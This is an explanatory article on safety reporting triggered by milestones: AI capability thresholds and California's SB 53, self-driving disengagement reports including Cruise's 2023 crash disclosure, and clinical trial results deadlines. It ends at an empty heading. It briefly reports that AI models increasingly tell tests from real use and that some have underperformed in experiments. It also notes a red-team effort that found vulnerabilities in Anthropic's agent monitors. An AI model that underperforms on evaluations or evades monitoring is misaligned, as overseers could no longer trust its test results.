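# Public safety reporting triggered by milestones in competitive AI development

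## What milestone-triggered safety reporting is

Milestone-triggered safety reporting requires the developer of a risky technology to disclose safety information when a defined event, the milestone, occurs. In AI, the milestone is usually the release of a new model or the discovery during testing that a model has some dangerous ability. Other fields had such duties first. Sponsors of many clinical trials must post their results within a year of the trial's end, and companies testing self-driving cars in California have had to report disengagements, the moments when a car switched from automated to human driving because the system failed or the test driver judged it necessary. Some of these duties come from law, while others are public promises that a company can later rewrite.

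The case for milestone-triggered safety reporting starts from the fact that developers know things about their models that people outside the company mostly don't. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), these include what data a model was trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did in internal tests.

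### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to measure, so laws usually rely on the amount of computation used in training. The threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations in California's SB 53 and 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies. The main advantage of this measure is that a developer can estimate it before training begins. But it is becoming a worse proxy for danger, because developers can now make a model more capable by using more computation while it runs, as Bengio and colleagues note, and a count of training operations leaves that out. The threshold also determines only which developers a law covers, not when they have to report.

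A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer must take further action, either by law or because it has promised to. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the leading companies' thresholds for cyberattacks. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's "High" level is by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". Someone still has to choose a test for this ability and the score that counts as reaching the threshold.

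Thresholds of this kind appear in a safety framework, the document in which a developer sets out how it will assess severe risks and what it will do at each threshold. For example, if a model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer adds specified security measures and restrictions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025. Nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds. Only seven addressed elicitation, which is testers' use of prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training to bring out a model's full ability.

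A model report accompanies a single model and describes its test results, risks and safeguards. Companies call it a system card or model card, and the term in SB 53 is "transparency report". A risk report is broader and comes out periodically. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provides for risk reports in its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). These reports assess the overall risk from the company's models and explain how the models' abilities, the threats and the safeguards relate to one another.

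Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, prefer to define it by task, counting any model that does privileged work in the company, such as AI research or making training data, even if the public can use the same model. Under either definition, the time before release matters because a reporting duty that begins at release would miss it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, recounts that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattack, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it.

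### The six parts of a scheme

Six parts are enough to describe a reporting scheme and to compare it with another:

1. the event that triggers the report
2. who decides that the event has happened
3. what the report must contain
4. when it is due
5. who reads it
6. what happens if it is missing or false

Larkfield is an invented company, and L4 is its invented model. Larkfield's safety framework sets a cyber threshold, which a model crosses if it can break into and take over a well-defended corporate network with no human help. The framework tests this by giving the model ten attempts at a simulated network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. (Simulations of that length exist, and Anterola and colleagues use results from one as public evidence of what AI agents can do.) Three complete attacks out of ten count as crossing the threshold, and this is the trigger. Larkfield's own safety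 team runs the test and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

In March, L4 completes three attacks. Larkfield must now write a report giving the score, the set-up of the test and the safeguards it will add. The report is due within 30 days or on the day of release, whichever comes first. Larkfield publishes one version on its website and sends a regulator a fuller one, which includes details that would help an attacker. The regulator can fine Larkfield if it publishes nothing or something it knows to be false.

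Most of the difficulty is in the second part. All 32 steps have to succeed, so the chance of a complete attack is the product of the chances of each step. Anterola and colleagues model sequential attacks the same way. If L4 has a 95% chance at every step and the ten attempts are independent, a complete attack succeeds with probability 0.95^32, or about 19%, and the chance of three or more successes in ten is about 30%. If slightly better tools raise the chance at each step to 97%, the chance of a complete attack rises to about 38%, and the chance of crossing the threshold to about 79%. Larkfield's own employees choose the tools, and this two-point gain from better elicitation is enough that Larkfield would probably owe a report it otherwise probably would not.

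Tests can also understate a model's capabilities even when everyone runs them carefully. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that some have underperformed in experiments.

A release is much easier for outsiders to check, since anyone can see that a model is on sale, though people can still disagree about whether an updated version counts as a new model. With a release trigger, the public gets the information only when the product arrives, after the developer has already decided to release it.

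### Reports by calendar and reports of accidents

Milestone-triggered reporting differs from reporting on a fixed calendar, which requires a report every quarter or year regardless of what has happened. A developer cannot delay a calendar report by declining to notice something, but a great deal can change between reports, and one is due even when little has changed. A milestone report is supposed to arrive when there is news, but the developer usually has some control over the milestone.

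Accident reports come after something has gone wrong, and they have shorter deadlines. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI tells developers how they can comply with the AI Act. According to Kodama and Chen's summary, its signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The weak point is detection, because a company has to find out that its model contributed to the harm before it can report it.

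Real schemes mix the three. California's SB 53 requires a public report when a model is released. It also requires summaries of the risks of internal use, sent to a state office every three months by default, and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days (text in the legal archive behind AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

### What publication is for

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and convened a group of scholars to find another approach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which resulted, makes the fullest argument for this kind of reporting and sums up its position as "trust but verify". SB 53 followed, and an analysis for the California State Assembly describes it as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations.

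The "trust" half reflects that developers understand their own technology better than anyone else does, so a sensible policy draws on what they know. The "verify" half comes from history. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research on their products, and energy companies did not fully share their internal findings on climate change with policymakers. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. They argue that a company that profits from a product should not be the only one able to see the evidence on its dangers. So the law should require developers to publish that evidence, and people with no stake in the product should be able to check it.

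Publishing safety reports is meant to help several groups. Users and buyers, including governments, can make better-informed choices, and firms that build on another company's model can adjust their own precautions. Researchers and journalists can criticise the reports, which matters because people outside government are often the first to spot a technology's harms. Lawmakers get evidence on whether voluntary practice is good enough or rules are needed. In SB 53, the California legislature found that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently.

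The last purpose of reporting is to put pressure on developers with weaker safety practices. Bommasani and colleagues argue that if safety measures are public and verified, developers that fall short will stand out and attract scrutiny, creating a "race to the top". This prediction depends as much on verification as on disclosure. Charnock and colleagues expect a similar effect inside companies, which could improve their practices to look best in class once a rival has publicly shown better ones. Both arguments are about incentives, and Bommasani and colleagues concede that the effects of transparency are diffuse and often hard to measure.

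Their case for verification is the stronger part. Outside evaluators can be more numerous and more varied in background than any company team, and they have no commercial tie to the developer. Many also risk losing their accounts, because companies' terms of service often forbid this kind of testing. The group therefore discusses legal protection for good-faith researchers, along with protection for employees who report wrongdoing. External review is a deeper form of checking, in which an outside body examines a developer's safety claims with access to material that the public does not see. Charnock and colleagues cite the case of David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities that a reader of a published document could hardly have found.

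Some critics say that disclosure gives away trade secrets and helps attackers. Others say that it achieves too little, and that companies will publish documents instead of changing what they do, a practice called transparency washing. Bommasani and colleagues reply to the first group that the industry is so opaque that it could disclose much more without giving up anything of value. A 2024 index of 14 major developers gave them average scores of 47% for transparency about risks and 31% for transparency about safeguards, and much of the missing information already exists inside the companies. Their argument seems right for test results and safety procedures, but it is less convincing for information that would reveal a company's direction to rivals. They mostly concede the second group's point, agreeing that transparency does not guarantee accountability and that it needs clear standards and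 people who will act on what they read.

### How it goes wrong, and why competition makes it worse

Schemes of this kind fail in three main ways, and Larkfield can illustrate all of them.

- Gaming the trigger or the metric: Larkfield gives L4 poor tools, so that the test ends at two successes and no report falls due.
- Selective disclosure: Larkfield publishes the run in which its safeguards blocked every attack and leaves out the run in which they did not.
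- Incomparable test methods: a rival tests on a 12-step network with fifty attempts, and nobody can tell whose model is more dangerous.

A company in a race has a stronger motive to do any of these than a monopolist, which might do them out of convenience. Suppose that Larkfield tests its model rigorously, declares that it has reached the milestone and spends two months on safeguards. It has then told its customers that its product is dangerous, and a competitor with an equally capable model and a less demanding test has gained two months. Bengio and colleagues note more generally that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk can lose ground to firms that put speed first, and that delaying for more testing can reduce market share.

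The same pressure affects what companies publish. Readers see only published reports, so a developer that discloses problems can look worse than one that publishes nothing. Developers also have little to gain from a common test, because it would rank them and one would come last. Anterola and colleagues connect this pressure to the triggers themselves. While thresholds remain hard to compare or audit, a company can release quickly and still claim commitments like those of its competitors. Once one company adopts a weaker trigger, the others come under pressure to match it.

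Anthropic, a leading developer, has said plainly that its safety promises depend partly on what competitors do. It once committed to keeping the risks of its own models at an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Since February 2026, its policy has separated what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It says this has not yet happened, and a company has its own reasons to prefer looser commitments.

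Publication can also intensify the race. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company disclosed that it had moved a large share of its computing power from serving customers to internal AI research, its competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own research. The researchers suggest giving the public a summary of such figures and sending the details to regulators or to outside reviewers under a confidentiality agreement.

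## California's self-driving disengagement reports, 2014 to 2026

California published safety figures on the competitive self-driving industry long before it asked anything similar of AI companies. In 2014 its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began requiring every company testing self-driving cars on public roads to file a yearly count of disengagements. Journalists used these counts to compare companies, and the companies complained about them almost every year. The DMV abolished the requirement in April 2026.

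### The rule and its trigger

The milestone that triggered reporting was the permit a company needed to test self-driving cars on public roads. From the day it received the permit, the company had to keep records of disengagements. By 1 January each year it had to send the DMV a summary covering the twelve months to the end of November. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, required the summary to give the miles each car had driven itself in each month. For each disengagement, the summary also had to give the type of road, the cause, and whether the car, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had started it.

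A company testing self-driving cars needed a deployment permit before it could charge passengers. Driving under that permit was exempt from disengagement reports, as the DMV noted when it released the figures for 2025 in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The public therefore got figures while the cars were tested with a trained driver at the wheel, and stopped getting them when the same cars reached the commercial milestone of carrying paying customers. In 2024 a bill in the state legislature, *CA AB3061*, would have required companies to report disengagements, collisions and traffic violations during both testing and deployment, but it did not become law.

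Legally, a disengagement was a switch out of autonomous mode made either when "a failure of the autonomous technology is detected" or "when the safe operation ..." the test driver to take immediate control. For cars without a driver, the standard was whether safety required someone to turn the system off.

Both branches of the rule left a lot to the company's judgment. Suppose a test driver brakes because a cyclist is wobbling near the car. The company has to decide whether safety required the driver to take over. It can replay the scene in a simulator, and if the simulated car slows down in time, it can conclude that the driver was being cautious and leave the event out. Another company might report every takeover. Both readings of the rule are reasonable, but one company's total could be many times the other's.

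The DMV knew about this. Its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), published with a draft of new rules, proposed that companies report a disengagement even if they later determined through simulation that it had been unnecessary. But the DMV does not seem to have had a settled reading of the old rule either. Its *Final Statement of Reasons*, which accompanied the rules it adopted in 2026, describes the old duty as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, which is much broader than the old rule's definition.

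### What the companies reported

The first reports covered late 2014 to November 2015. According to Government Technology's *Self-Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers Thousands of Times*, Google had 341 disengagements in 424,331 miles, or 0.8 per 1,000 miles. Mercedes-Benz had 967 in 1,337 miles, or 723 per 1,000 miles, about 900 times Google's rate. Google's cars may well have been much better, but a gap that large probably also reflects differences in how the two companies tested and what they counted. Tesla reported zero disengagements and did not state its mileage.

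Companies publicized their disengagement rates when the figures were favorable. In *Accelerating pace of learning* (2017), Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, cited the fall in its rate from 0.8 to 0.2 as a sign of progress. Waymo (2019) announced a further fall to 0.09. In February 2020, on the day the next figures came out, the company said the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology. Its rate had improved again, so poor results can't explain the change in position.

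Kyle Vogt, co-founder of the General Motors-backed self-driving company Cruise, called California's disengagement reports "woefully inadequate for most uses beyond those of the DMV" in January 2020 (Claims Journal, 2020). A year later, Cruise advertised one "reportable disengagement" per 28,520 miles in a blog post quoted by The Robot Report.

The 2019 figures below, an example of the information available to readers, come from Claims Journal, VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* and The Verge Today's *California DMV self driving car disengagement report data*.

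| Company | Self-driven test miles, 2019 | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 1.45 million | 0.076 | 13,219 |
| Cruise | 831,040 | 0.082 | 12,221 |
| Zoox | over 60,000 | about 0.6 | about 1,700 |
| Aurora | 13,429 | 10.6 | about 94 |

It is tempting to read this as a league table with Waymo just ahead of Cruise and Aurora far behind. Neither conclusion holds up.

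The difference between Waymo's and Cruise's rates could be due to chance. The rates imply about 110 disengagements for Waymo and 68 for Cruise. If disengagements happen independently of one another, these counts are uncertain by about 19% and 24%, so Waymo's underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.09 and Cruise's from about 0.06 to 0.10. The companies also drove in different places. Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, while Waymo also tested in suburban Mountain View and on freeways.

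Aurora's disengagement rate was about 140 times Waymo's, which is too large a gap to be chance. But Aurora was using the road mainly to find out what its software got wrong. According to Claims Journal, it drove 39,729 test miles that year and let the car drive itself for only a third of them, while running more than 750,000 simulated tests a day. Testing for that purpose produces more disengagements per mile than driving the same familiar streets over and over, so the rates alone don't show how much of the gap came from a difference in quality. A DMV spokesman, Marty Greenstein, said at the time that the reports "are not intended to compare one company with another".

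### The same car on two routes

Road type alone can change a company's rate several times over. Take an invented car that disengages once every 1,000 miles in the city and once every 10,000 miles on the freeway. Its overall rate per 1,000 miles is a weighted average:

rate = (freeway share × 0.1) + (city share × 1.0)

Now let it drive 100,000 test miles in a year.

| Mix of miles | Freeway disengagements | City disengagements | Rate per 1,000 miles |
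|---|---|---|---|
| 90% freeway, 10% city | 9 | 10 | 0.19 |
| 10% freeway, 90% city | 1 | 90 | 0.91 |

The car and its software are identical in both rows, but the second rate is almost five times the first. A worse car can also have a lower rate than a better one. If a competitor's car disengages twice as often on both kinds of road but drives the freeway-heavy mix, its rate is 0.38, less than half the better car's 0.91 in the city.

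Google raised this problem in its first report, in a passage quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google's autonomous cars can't be trusted yet* (2016). It pointed out that its cars spent more time on complicated streets than the average American driver does, and attributed 89% of its reportable disengagements to those streets.

The rule required companies to report the type of road for each disengagement, but only a monthly total for miles driven. Without miles by road type, nobody outside a company could work out its rate of disengagements per freeway mile or correct for the mix of roads it drove on.

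### Ways to get a better number

Companies therefore had several ways to lower their rate without improving the car, the simplest being to drive easier miles. Vogt argued that the metric was pushing companies to test and give demonstrations in easier places, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. Cruise had an interest in saying this because it tested in a hard city, but driving easier miles does lower the rate. The law firm Fenwick made a similar criticism in *Autonomous vehicle reporting data is driving AV innovation right off the road*, adding that the metric favoured road testing over simulation, which it thought more informative.

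Companies could also do their difficult testing in other states. Claims Journal reported that Arizona and Florida had become centres for testing partly because they had no disclosure requirements. In December 2016, Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without a testing permit, arguing that they needed so much human supervision that the law did not cover them. The DMV revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber sent them to Arizona by truck.

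A more dangerous possibility is that test drivers wait too long to take over. Even a short delay matters, since a car at 30 miles per hour travels 13 metres in a second. *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* explains that companies train these drivers to take over if they feel at all uncomfortable, so a cautious driver worsens the company's statistics. Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving project before heading Aurora, told Claims Journal that measuring companies by disengagements creates an "odd incentive" for drivers to hesitate. He did not accuse any company of giving in to that incentive.

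The reports also left out a lot of driving. The DMV did not count driving on private roads, in simulation, or with systems below Level 3 on the industry's scale of automation. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under some conditions and a person only has to be ready to take over. The last exclusion mattered most for Tesla, which collected data from its customers' cars around the world to develop full self-driving. For all of 2019, Tesla reported one 12-mile autonomous trip around Palo Alto and no disengagements.

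### Why anyone defended the reports

The best argument for disengagement reports was that the public had no better information. Claims Journal pointed out that Americans had no other standardised figures on self-driving cars, and The Robot Report considered the reports the best information available, while accepting that self-reported figures might be inaccurate. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in self-driving cars, thought some of the companies' objections were valid and others came across as "disingenuous". The companies complained that the numbers lacked context, but the rule required them to supply that context in writing, and McPherson thought they were not explaining the disengagements well enough.

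The reports had uses besides ranking. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* used the 2016 filings to show who was testing, how much and what was going wrong. Waymo accounted for more than 95% of that year's self-driven miles. The reporting requirement was also enforceable, at least against companies that filed nothing. In February 2021 the DMV suspended the permit of Kaizr, a small company that had tested on public roads without submitting a report.

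Safety could be measured by crashes instead, which matter more than disengagements and leave less room for interpretation, but serious crashes are so rare that a company has to drive many miles to show that its car is safe. If a car has serious crashes at a rate of λ per mile, the probability that it drives n miles without one is e^(−λn). To show with 95% confidence that its car's rate is below λ, a company has to drive about 3/λ miles without a serious crash, because a car with a rate of λ would have only a 5% chance of doing so.

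Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND did this calculation for deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US traffic death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance. Any death would raise the number of miles needed.

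It takes fewer miles to demonstrate a low rate of less severe crashes. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in the places where it operates is 0.22 crashes involving a serious injury or worse per million miles. By the same formula, a company would have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that its rate is no higher. That is still more than the roughly 9 million miles that all permit holders together drove in California testing in the year to November 2025.

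Waymo now drives enough to make the comparison, and puts its own rate at 0.02. It leaves Atlanta out of its city comparisons because it has not driven enough there for a statistically significant result. These figures are much closer to what the public wants to know than a disengagement rate, though Waymo does the analysis itself. But they exist only because its cars have already driven a very large number of miles among the public. In 2019, while Waymo was still testing, its 110 or so disengagements were enough to show a trend, but not how that trend related to the risk of a crash.

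### Cruise and the crash of October 2023

By 2023 Cruise was running driverless taxis in San Francisco under a deployment permit, so disengagement reports no longer covered much of its driving. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, has separately required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Its Standing General Order applies nationwide and covers both commercial service and testing. California's own crash reports, which also began in 2014, covered only testing.

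On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Then, with the woman trapped underneath, it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met regulators the next day. The DMV later said that the video it saw ended when the taxi first stopped, that Cruise did not mention any further movement, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise disputed this, saying it had shown the full video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that employees had meant to play the full video but that internet problems had probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. The employees knew about the dragging and did not point it out. Cruise also left the dragging out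 of its early written reports to NHTSA.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. Vogt, by then chief executive, resigned in November. The financial penalties came the following year:

- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi services, for withholding information
- $1.5 million to NHTSA, for incomplete crash reports
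- a $500,000 criminal fine, in an agreement with federal prosecutors under which Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence an investigation

These penalties total about $2.1 million, very little for a company in which General Motors had invested billions. The suspension hurt Cruise far more because it stopped the driverless service in its home city. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

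Cruise had stronger reasons to be open about this crash than any company has to be open about a disengagement. The crash was on video, the victim was in hospital, and several agencies were asking about it. Cruise still left out the worst part, and the DMV found out only because another agency knew more. A company that leaves a doubtful disengagement out of its annual summary runs almost no risk of being found out, because it has the only detailed record.

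### What replaced disengagements

The draft the DMV published in April 2025 kept the reports and made them stricter, with monthly filing, standard categories and the rule against excusing disengagements by simulation. The DMV then described the reports as a way to learn which situations gave the cars trouble. By December it had agreed to remove the requirement entirely, noting in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* that the industry was "collectively opposed" to expanding disengagement reporting.

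Its stated reason was that disengagements often happen for routine or discretionary reasons, so they have the weakest connection to safety of the measures it had considered. That criticism is fair, but the 2025 draft had addressed a different complaint, that companies were not all counting the same events. Abolishing the count meant nobody could find out whether a stricter definition would have worked. The industry won other arguments in the same revision. The SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, objected that the DMV had dropped a requirement for external signals showing emergency crews what a car was doing.

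The state approved the new rules on 28 April 2026, as the DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The main reporting duties began 120 days after the rules took effect, which means late August if the count starts from approval. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* sets out these duties for testing:

| Report | What counts | When due |
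|---|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably. No numerical cut-off | Monthly |
| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and has to be retrieved or driven by a person, on the spot or remotely. No minimum duration | Monthly |
| Hard braking | Speed falls by at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more | Monthly |
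| Miles | All self-driven miles on public roads, for each car and type of testing permit | Monthly |
| Crashes | Crashes in California covered by the June 2025 version of the federal order | Federal deadlines |
| Police notices | Any notice from an officer alleging that a self-driving car broke a traffic law | Within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority |

Companies must still report crashes even if NHTSA withdraws its order, because California's rule would continue to apply the 2025 version. The DMV also largely closed the old gap in reporting after commercial deployment. Under the proposed rules, as the DMV summarised them in February 2026, companies would report system failures, immobilisations, miles and crashes in deployment as well as in testing. They would report hard braking only in testing.

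Hard braking is the easiest of the new measures to compare, because the car's own instruments can detect it without anyone judging why it happened. Braking counts as hard if the car slows by about 7 miles per hour at roughly half the acceleration of gravity. The measure applies only at higher speeds, so a company that tests mainly on city streets with 25-mile-per-hour limits will have few events to report, however its cars brake. The DMV chose this restriction because unexpected braking is more dangerous on faster roads and because it did not want to collect reports of harmless manoeuvres.

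A fixed cut-off also gives companies an incentive to avoid hard braking. A company could avoid reporting by tuning its software to brake at 4.9 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car travelling at 35 miles per hour needs about 25 metres to stop, compared with about 15 metres at 8 metres per second squared. If a child runs into the road, the harder stop is the right one, but the company would have to report it. The DMV also dropped a plan to make companies explain the causes of each braking event, so readers will see what the car detected and how hard it braked, but often not whether the braking was justified.

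Companies still have to judge what counts as a system failure. The new rule closes the simulation loophole, because companies must report these failures whatever a simulation predicts, but it counts a takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction. Suppose every sensor is working but the car misjudges a gap in traffic, so the driver grabs the wheel. A company could call this a malfunction, since the definition includes degraded performance, or call it a precaution and leave it out. The old rule covered such a takeover whenever safety required it, so the new one may miss some of the most important events.

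Immobilisations are harder to hide, because people can see a car stuck in a traffic lane. But a stop does not count if a remote worker gives the car advice and it then drives on by itself, so a company with more or better remote workers can report fewer immobilisations with the same car.

The new rules also do little to fix the route problem. Companies now give the coordinates of each failure, immobilisation and braking event, which is an improvement on "street" or "freeway". But they still report total miles for each car, not miles by road type, so the invented car above would still get two very different rates from its two routes. The cars already record where they drive, so requiring companies to split their miles between freeways and city streets would have been a small addition and made the rates much easier to compare.

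## Clinical trial results and the one-year deadline

US law requires the sponsor of a clinical trial, usually the company or university responsible for it, to post the results within a year of the day the trial finishes collecting its main data. That date is harder to dispute than whether an event in a self-driving car counted as a disengagement. The results go on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database run by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Congress created this duty in section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA), and a rule in force since 18 January 2017 clarified and expanded it. In each of the main studies of compliance, sponsors missed the deadline for most trials.

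### Which trials, and what sponsors must post

The law covers interventional trials, in which researchers give participants a treatment instead of only observing them. The treatment must be a drug, biological product or device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. According to the law firm McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, the trial must also have at least one of three links to the United States: a trial site in the country, FDA permission to test an experimental product on people, or a product made in the country and exported for research. Phase 1 trials, the first small tests of a drug in people, are exempt, as are feasibility studies of devices. A trial that ended before the 2017 rule is also exempt if the FDA has never approved the product.

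The one-year deadline starts at "primary completion". MDedge's *Despite requirement, only 13% of clinical trials report results* explains this as the end of data collection for the primary outcome, or the end of the trial if the sponsor stops it early. The primary outcome is the main thing the trial is designed to measure. Suppose a drug trial's primary outcome is blood pressure after 12 weeks, and the last participant is measured on 3 March 2025. The results are due by 3 March 2026, even if the researchers keep recording side effects for another two years.

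Sponsors report results in standard tables. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors Regarding Unpublished Clinical Trial*, these tables cover how many participants joined and dropped out, their demographics, the primary and secondary outcomes with any statistical tests, and the adverse events. Sponsors must also post the trial's protocol and statistical analysis plan. The National Library of Medicine, part of the NIH, checks the quality of each submission.

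A sponsor can get more time in two ways. If it is seeking or plans to seek FDA approval for a product that is not yet approved, it can certify this before the deadline and delay the results for up to two years from the certification. It can also request an extension for good cause. In rare cases, it can request a waiver, which removes the duty to submit results. Certification accommodates competition by letting a company lawfully withhold an unapproved drug's results from rivals while it seeks approval.

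### What a late report can cost

A sponsor that breaks the trial reporting rules faces a fine of up to $10,000 "for all violations adjudicated in a single proceeding", according to the law as quoted in the FDA's March 2026 warning letter to Duchesnay, a Canadian drug company. A daily fine, also up to $10,000, starts only if the sponsor has received a formal notice and still hasn't corrected the violation 30 days later. This is milder than the penalty people often describe, which is $10,000 for every day that results are late. Inflation adjustments have raised the daily maximum to $15,107, according to Greenberg Traurig.

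A sponsor that posts nothing for three years, then posts its results within 30 days of a formal FDA notice, can owe at most $10,000 under the amounts in the statute. If it waits 130 days after the notice, it can owe another $1 million for the last 100 of them. The large fine therefore applies only to sponsors that ignore a notice, and a sponsor that expects no notice has little to fear from being late. The government can also withhold federal grants, which matters more to universities than to companies.

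### How many trials report on time

Measuring compliance requires knowing which trials the law covers. In *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (2015), Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues used an algorithm based on advice from the National Library of Medicine to identify 13,327 trials that were very likely covered between 2008 and 2013. Sponsors reported results within a year for 13.4% of these trials, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Few trial sponsors meet data reporting deadlines* (2015). The rate was 17% for trials funded by industry, 8.1% for those funded by the NIH and 5.7% for those with other government or academic funding.

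That period was an unusually weak test of the law. The government had not finished writing the detailed rule, and Anderson and colleagues said this was partly why nobody had enforced the duty, according to The Hospitalist.

*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined the first trials due under the final rule. The researchers downloaded the whole registry every month from March 2018 to September 2019 and removed trials that the law did not cover, that were not yet due or that had a certificate of delay. Of the remaining 4,209 trials, 1,722 (40.9%) had reported on time. This count is lenient in one respect, because it includes results that sponsors had submitted but the National Library of Medicine was still checking.

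Industry was again ahead, with odds of reporting on time (trials on time divided by trials not on time) about three times those of universities and other sponsors outside industry and the US government. Trials run by US government bodies also lagged behind industry in these data, according to *Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov*. The odds were almost twelve times as high for sponsors with many trials as for sponsors with few.

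In *Evaluation of compliance with legal requirements under the FDA Amendments Act 2007*, DeVito and Goldacre repeated the exercise with data from January 2021. They found that twice as many trials were due to report results, and almost the same share had reported on time.

| Study | Trials due | Reported within a year | Reported at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, 2008 to 2013 | 13,327 | 13.4% | 38.3% |
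| DeVito and colleagues, September 2019 | 4,209 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| DeVito and Goldacre, January 2021 | 8,863 | 39.5% | 68.8% |

The jump between the first two rows is partly real and partly due to differences in which trials each team counted. Cancer research shows a similar rise by another measure. *Evaluation of Oncology Trial Results Reporting Over a 10-Year Period* followed 12,240 trials and counted results in either the registry or a journal. The share with results within two years of completion rose from 5.1% for trials completed in or before 2007 to 39.1% for those completed in 2017. The FDA fined no one in that time, so reporting can improve a good deal without fines.

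Many sponsors that missed the deadline were only slightly late. In the 2019 data, the median time from primary completion to submission was 424 days, 59 days over the limit. Even trial results for approved drugs tend to be posted late. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024, and their average time to public posting exceeded a year.

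### The missing results in 2026

On 13 April 2026, the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be subject to the reporting requirement and past their deadline had no results in the registry. Two weeks earlier, it had messaged more than 2,200 companies and researchers, responsible for over 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily. Some recipients had submitted results that had not yet passed the library's quality check.

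An independent tracker run by the University of Oxford gives a lower figure for missing results, 21.5%, according to *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial* by TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial transparency.

The two figures differ because each organisation must compile its own list of covered trials. The tracker relies on public registry data, which omit some of the fields needed to decide whether a trial is covered. The FDA can also consult companies' confidential applications. TranspariMED blames the way Congress wrote the law, which can force officials to search through a trial's files to find out whether the law covers it. The trials may also come from different years. The tracker follows those due since January 2018. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov*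 (2026) points out that the FDA did not disclose the period it had examined or its mix of drugs and devices. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell how much of the eight-point gap comes from each cause.

Both figures count a trial as reported even if its results were three years late, so comparing 29.6% missing with 40.9% on time would wrongly suggest that compliance had risen sharply. The better comparison is with the Oxford group's figures of 36% of results missing in 2019 and 31% in 2021. The 21.5% figure is an improvement on those, though some of the improvement is automatic, because the older trials counted have had more years to report.

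### The enforcement record

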